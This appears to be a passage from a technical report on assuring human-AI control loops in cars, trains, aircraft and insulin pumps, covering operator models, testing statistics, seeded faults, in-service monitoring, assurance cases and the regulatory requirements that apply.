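Sensitivity analysis can also show that a conclusion is sound even though the number behind it is uncertain. In the lorry example, the risk is 19% if α is 0.5 and 52% if α is 1. The 33% estimate is therefore too uncertain to quote as the driver's real risk, but the whole range is far above the required maximum of 0.1%.

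#### Models fitted to data

Researchers can also estimate the operator's behaviour from observations. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) compares two models of when people take over from an automated car. Both calculate the probability of not taking over from the person's belief b that the car can handle an incident:

P(no takeover) = S(b·r_success + (1 − b)·r_failure),

where the two r values describe how good or bad each outcome is for the person, and S is an S-shaped curve that converts the total into a probability. In one model b is constant for each type of incident, and in the other it changes with trust. The model that included trust predicted people's decisions better.

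With invented values of 2 for success and −4 for failure, and the standard logistic curve for S, a person with b = 0.9 takes over about 20% of the time, and one with b = 0.6 about 60%. A safety analysis that used a constant b could greatly overestimate how often a driver who has come to trust the car will take over.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) presents a model that updates its estimates of the driver's mental state during the takeover, which improved its predictions over short periods. The paper also examines one takeover that ended in a collision when the driver changed lanes in front of a vehicle approaching from behind. The model first flagged the risk 6.8 seconds after the takeover, and the collision came at 9.4 seconds.

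That left 2.6 seconds, slightly less than the average takeover time in the experiments described earlier. It would be enough for automatic braking or steering, but many drivers would respond too late. The researchers picked this case at random from takeovers that ended in a collision, so it does not show how often the model would raise a false alarm.

A monitor can account for the uncertainty in predictions about people. Shuyang Dong and colleagues (2025) predict a range of possible futures and calculate how well that range satisfies a safety requirement. They report that this improved safety in case studies of diabetes management and semi-autonomous driving. The predicted range still has to be accurate for people and situations outside the data used to build it.

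#### Language models as simulated operators

Most work on language models in cars uses them to talk to drivers. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) cites 2025 projects that use them to personalise a driving assistant or to persuade drivers to adjust their other activities while driving. Using a language model to simulate the driver is a separate application that requires different evidence.

The closest large test comes from psychology, where Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur does not share human limits. In one of their tests it recalled 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven.

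This matters for control loops because many of their failures come from such limits. A simulated pilot with a nearly perfect memory might never forget that capture was disarmed, which would make a dangerous autopilot look safe. Rushby's one-line rule for a forgetful pilot is a harder test of the autopilot, though a much cruder description of a person.

Language models could still suggest unusual operator behaviour for a model checker to examine, since a poor suggestion would waste only some computing time. Before replacing people with a language model in safety trials, a developer should compare it with real operators in the same simulator. The comparison needs to include missed alarms and the slowest responses, because a language model can predict most choices correctly and still be wrong about the few that cause accidents.

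## Testing, monitoring in service and the case for deployment

The accuracy of a control loop model depends on its assumptions about people, so developers also run trials with real operators. Trials can reveal behaviour the model omits, and they measure common problems well, but they provide much weaker evidence that a serious failure is rare.

### The rule of three

Testers count demands, which are occasions when the loop has to respond correctly, such as a train meeting an obstacle. If each demand fails independently with probability p, the probability that n demands in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving

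(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim with 95% confidence that a loop fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 in total.

For the strictest targets, such as the 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Sifakis gives, testing alone is therefore hopeless.

### Why people weaken the claim

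The rule of three assumes that demands in the trial are like demands in service, but operators learn during a trial. Suppose 100 drivers each take over from an automated car 300 times in a simulator and never fail. That makes 30,000 demands, but the drivers soon expect the next takeover. On the road, a driver may go months without one, so nearly every takeover is a surprise. The trial included only 100 surprise takeovers, one per driver, so the strongest claim it supports for them is a failure rate of at most 3 in 100.

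Drivers also differ. If 1 driver in 100 fails a tenth of all takeovers and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 100 drivers has a 37% chance of including none of the weak ones, and the trial would then record no failures. Testing 3,000 drivers ten times each would be far more informative.

A short trial also shows only the operators' initial reliance, which is low. Practice and low reliance both make the loop look safer than it will be in service.

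The choice of operators can have the same effect. Test pilots know the aircraft unusually well and expect things to go wrong. After the 737 MAX accidents, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) recommended that the industry define what a representative crew is. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) addresses that recommendation.

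### Seeded faults and surprise events

Testers can reduce the number of demands by creating the rare part of the failure themselves. Take a train whose AI module brakes for every obstacle it detects, so that the driver has to deal only with the obstacles it misses. The target is that fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000 gets past both:

P(AI misses) × P(driver misses, given that the AI has missed) < 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

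Engineers can test the AI module on recordings, without a driver. If it detects about 3,700 obstacles without a miss, they can be 97.5% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. They can then hide an obstacle from the module during simulator runs. If drivers catch all 36 of these seeded faults, engineers can be equally confident that drivers miss fewer than 1 in 10. Together, the two results support the target with 95% confidence, and the tests use far fewer than 30,000 demands.

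The seeded faults have to resemble the module's real misses. If the module mostly misses obstacles in fog and the testers simulate misses in sunshine, even a perfect score is almost no evidence that drivers would catch the real ones. Recordings of real misses are the best source of faults to seed. Each fault should come as a surprise after a long uneventful run, and each driver should meet only one, because a driver who has just seen a miss will watch for the next.

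Engineers can also inject faults into the equipment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor bias, wrong timestamps, delays, lost network connections and low power among such faults. Testers should record whether the system detects each fault, contains it and switches to a safe fallback.

The same survey proposes a score that separates safe success from success by luck:

safe-success rate = tasks completed without an unacceptable violation / tasks attempted.

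If a robotaxi completes 990 of 1,000 trips but passes a cyclist too closely on 40 of those 990, its completion rate is 99% and its safe-success rate is 95%. The safe-success rate counts a near miss the same as a fatal collision, so testers should report severity separately.

### Monitoring in service

Monitoring checks whether the conditions behind the test results still hold as software changes, sensors age and operators find shortcuts. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, covers AI in equipment that runs physical processes in places such as power plants and waterworks. It recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every AI component under an identity distinct from those of human users and other machines. In the insulin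 loop described earlier, a log that recorded only "4 units delivered" would not show that the patient and the AI module had both ordered a dose.

Accidents are too rare to serve as a warning, so operators of a fleet need to count the events that precede them. Suppose a loop fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the person responds late on 1 in 100. If both rates double, 1,000 demands will typically include 20 late responses instead of 10, which chance alone would rarely produce. The same 1,000 demands would probably include no loop failure. Other useful warning signs are more frequent interventions by a safety filter and repeated attempts at the same task.

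#### Detecting a missed meal announcement

*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) studies "operational deviations", which occur when someone uses a system in a way it was not designed for. This puts the system into a configuration that nobody has tested, or for which the verification result is uncertain.

Their general method is to build a model of normal operation from past data and raise an alert when the system departs from it by more than a set threshold. Their example is an artificial pancreas, which is much like the insulin loop above. If the patient forgets to announce a meal, the pump gives no meal dose, and glucose can rise dangerously.

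The detector for missed announcements works in three steps:

1. It relates glucose and insulin readings across a stretch of two and a half hours, using a measure adapted from a standard model of how insulin lowers glucose.
2. It turns the resulting grid of numbers into a greyscale image.
3. A small neural network, trained separately for each patient, classifies the image as "unannounced meal" or "no meal".

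The data came from an earlier trial of automated insulin delivery. Of the twelve patients who completed it, five had enough records of snacks eaten without a meal dose, 55 snacks in all. For each snack, the period from half an hour before to two hours after served as an unannounced meal, and the next two and a half hours as the comparison.

Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69% across the five patients. Guessing would give 50%, because the two classes were the same size. A larger type of image network scored between 45% and 63%. Ngabonziza and colleagues call the approach promising but acknowledge that it worked less well for some patients.

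Even these modest figures may be too high. The researchers made about 28 images from each snack and report only a percentage split between training and test data. If images of one snack ended up in both sets, the network could have scored well by recognising the snack. The comparison periods also came straight after snacks, so the network may have learned to tell early from late digestion.

The detector would be unusable at this accuracy. Suppose it is right 64% of the time, whether or not there was a snack, and that a patient forgets to announce one snack every two days. Two days contain about 20 stretches of two and a half hours. Over that time, the detector would raise about seven false alarms and have a 64% chance of catching the snack, so only about 1 alarm in 12 would be correct. To limit false alarms to one a week, it would have to be right in about 98.5% of the stretches without a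 snack. CISA advises comparing false positives with how often the real event occurs.

The experiment also doesn't match the definition. Ngabonziza and colleagues want to detect "unknown-unknowns", but they trained the network on labelled examples of one deviation they already knew about. Nobody has such examples of a truly unforeseen use, so a monitor can only flag the data as unfamiliar, and somebody then has to find out why.

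### What a monitor should do once it fires

An alert that arrives too late, or that nobody has to act on, adds no protection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying five things for every monitored condition. For missed meals, with invented figures, they could be:

- assumption: the patient announces every meal;
- signal: a glucose reading every five minutes, and the record of announcements;
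- threshold: a rise of more than 2 mmol/L in half an hour without an announcement;
- response and deadline: ask "Have you eaten?" within five minutes;
- who resolves it: the patient, or a parent if the patient has not answered after ten minutes.

The response should match the strength of the evidence. If the alarm is false, asking a question takes a few seconds of the patient's time, whereas an automatic meal dose could cause an overdose. The detector also cannot distinguish a forgotten announcement from a pump that failed to deliver, and extra insulin is the right remedy for only some of these cases. If nobody answers, the loop should continue its ordinary small corrections within the limit on active insulin.

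More serious alerts may require taking authority away from the AI module. CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to a system without AI, and to plan how staff would bypass or replace the AI. For the pump, this could mean a fixed insulin rate chosen by a doctor. Stopping the pump is not always safe, because a patient without insulin also comes to harm. The AI module should regain authority only after somebody has found and corrected the cause. If it could restart itself, a persistent fault might switch it on and off repeatedly.

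### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions in between. A useful top claim for the insulin loop would name the people, the equipment and the conditions:

*When trained adults use this pump at home with software version 4, the patient, the AI module and the pump controller together cause a dangerous overdose on fewer than 1 in 10,000 patient-days.*

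The evidence in this example is hypothetical.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts have found the important causes of overdose | STPA by two separate teams, one including a patient | Few causes are hard for both teams to think of |
| The pump keeps active insulin within its limit, whoever orders a dose | Formal proof and pump tests | The pump has a record of every dose |
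| Patients respond to low-glucose alarms in time | Surprise alarms at home, by day and night | The sensor reads correctly |
| Overdoses are rare in normal use | 500 patients for 60 days without one | Patients go on behaving as they did in the trial |
| The assumptions still hold | Service records of response times, sensor errors and pen injections | Somebody reviews the records and can suspend the AI module |

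The trial provides exactly the 30,000 patient-days that the rule of three requires, but the rule assumes independent tests, and 60 days from the same person are not independent. The hazard analysis identifies causes that may never have occurred in the trial, and the proof covers sequences of orders that no patient tried.

Listing the assumptions side by side reveals a weakness that no single piece of evidence shows. Suppose the sensor reads 14 mmol/L when the true value is 8. The AI module orders 4 units of insulin, which is within the limit of 5 but would lower true glucose to about zero. The low-glucose alarm does not sound because it uses the same sensor. The proof and the alarm tests are still correct, but neither prevents the overdose. The manufacturer would need an independent check, such as a finger-prick reading before any large correction.

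Service data can also narrow the claim. If records show that 1 patient in 20 injects insulin with a pen and does not report it, the proof no longer supports the top claim for those patients. The manufacturer could exclude them or supply a pen that reports each dose to the pump.

An assurance case can still be badly wrong, especially if its writers already believe that the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry in 2009 examined the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people and did not involve AI. It found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe. Paying a reviewer to find faults in the argument is a good safeguard.

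### Graded levels of trustworthiness

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes six levels of strength for such claims. Each claim is specific to a system and its task, so the same robot can be at different levels for different tasks. The last column gives examples of evidence that would fit each level.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Role of the person | Example of evidence |
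|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim | Varies | Demonstrations only |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly fixed behaviour within physical limits | Supervises continuously | Repeatable tests of independent speed and force limits |
| T2 | Selected skills within set limits | Provides timely backup | Seeded faults that monitors and operators catch |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions | Helps on request | Tests in which the system asks for help early enough |
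| T4 | Several tasks, including specified failures | Need not respond at once | Safe behaviour after losing its planner or network |
| T5 | A claim that survives changes to the system | Governs the changes | Records of updates, repeated tests and withdrawn permissions |

An assessor looks at capability, safety, system assurance, evidence and governance. A system's level cannot exceed what its weakest safety-critical dimension supports, so a better benchmark score alone is not enough for promotion. A system can also drop a level when its evidence expires or an incident remains unresolved.

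Moving an automated car from T3 to T4 would change which evidence about the driver matters. At T3, the developer may rely on the driver taking over in time and has to test whether she does so in surprise takeovers. At T4, the developer has to show that the car reaches a safe state if she never responds. A level assigned to one car would still not cover fleet problems, such as the backlog of requests during the San Francisco blackout.

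The scale has no numerical thresholds, leaving those to each field's standards, so two assessors could reasonably give the same robot different levels. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that the proposal only partly turns governance into practice and does not cover a system's whole life cycle. They give their own framework full marks in the same comparison, so their rating deserves some caution.

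A higher level is also not always worth pursuing. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* about a different scale, for organisations that use generative AI to write software. Based on 18 interviews, they propose that trustworthiness depends on whether the AI's authority matches the organisation's ability to support it, though they have not yet tested this idea. The point seems to apply to robots too, since a machine in a fenced cell may never need more than T1.

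### Staged deployment

Some evidence can come only from real use. Neogi and colleagues propose first using new kinds of electric aircraft for work where the public benefit justifies more risk, such as fighting wildfires or bringing relief after hurricanes. Operators would collect data meant to reveal problems before they cause accidents.

This seems a fair way to accept unknown risks, but the evidence may transfer poorly. Operations involving smoke, improvised landing sites and highly motivated professional crews differ from routine air taxi flights over a city. The evidence would also accumulate slowly, since ten aircraft each making five flights a day would need 600 days to complete 30,000 flights.

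### What current rules require of the loop

#### Aviation

Rules for large airliners come closest to requiring evidence about the whole loop. Section 25.1302, added in 2013 by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires designs that minimise crew errors and help crews to detect and manage those that occur. Equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. A manufacturer cannot show compliance by examining the equipment alone. However, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, states that showing compliance with rules about human abilities often involves much interpretation.

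Section 25.1309 limits how often equipment may fail in ways that could destroy the aircraft, and requires alerts so that the crew can act. The hazard assessments made under this rule include a prediction of how the crew will respond to each failure, and Boeing's prediction for MCAS was wrong. According to a NIST database entry, the FAA revised its safety assessment rules in August 2024 to make them more comprehensive and consistent.

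Since the 737 MAX accidents, regulators and manufacturers have been working on how to validate those expected responses:

- Regulators asked two committees at SAE, an engineering standards body, to address the problem. Neogi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a subcommittee had begun drafting reports, but that the industry still had no well-established document on how to validate such assumptions.
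- EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2*, the page of a parallel European group, lists 30 June 2026 as the target date for its draft.
- FlightGlobal describes a proposed EASA memorandum with a structured method, which covers how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness quotes EASA as acknowledging that crews may not behave as applicants assumed.
- GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations made after the accidents and included assumptions about crews and pilot response time among its twelve main topics.

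Aviation rules therefore require the right thing, but the industry is still working out what counts as meeting them. Neogi and colleagues add that the rules implicitly treat the aircraft as the pilot's tool. This assumption is a poor fit for an AI module with its own authority.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Aircraft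 and cars fall mostly under their own legislation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly addresses what a system's design allows operators to do. A control room could have a clear display, a trained operator and a stop button, and the operator might still catch only half of the AI module's errors in time. The word "effectively" in the article could justify asking for the share of errors caught in time, but the article does not set a success rate or require a trial with surprise faults. Much will depend on the technical standards that explain how to comply.

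#### AI in operational technology

CISA's voluntary guidance includes several recommendations about the whole installation. It advises owners to test AI first on separate equipment and later with real hardware connected, and to add the new ways the combined system can fail to their safety procedures. CISA also warns that operators may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

The guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and it lists detecting AI errors among the benefits of human involvement. Its advice on human-in-the-loop decisions does not include measuring how many errors operators detect. A plant owner could measure this by seeding faults and counting how many the operators catch.
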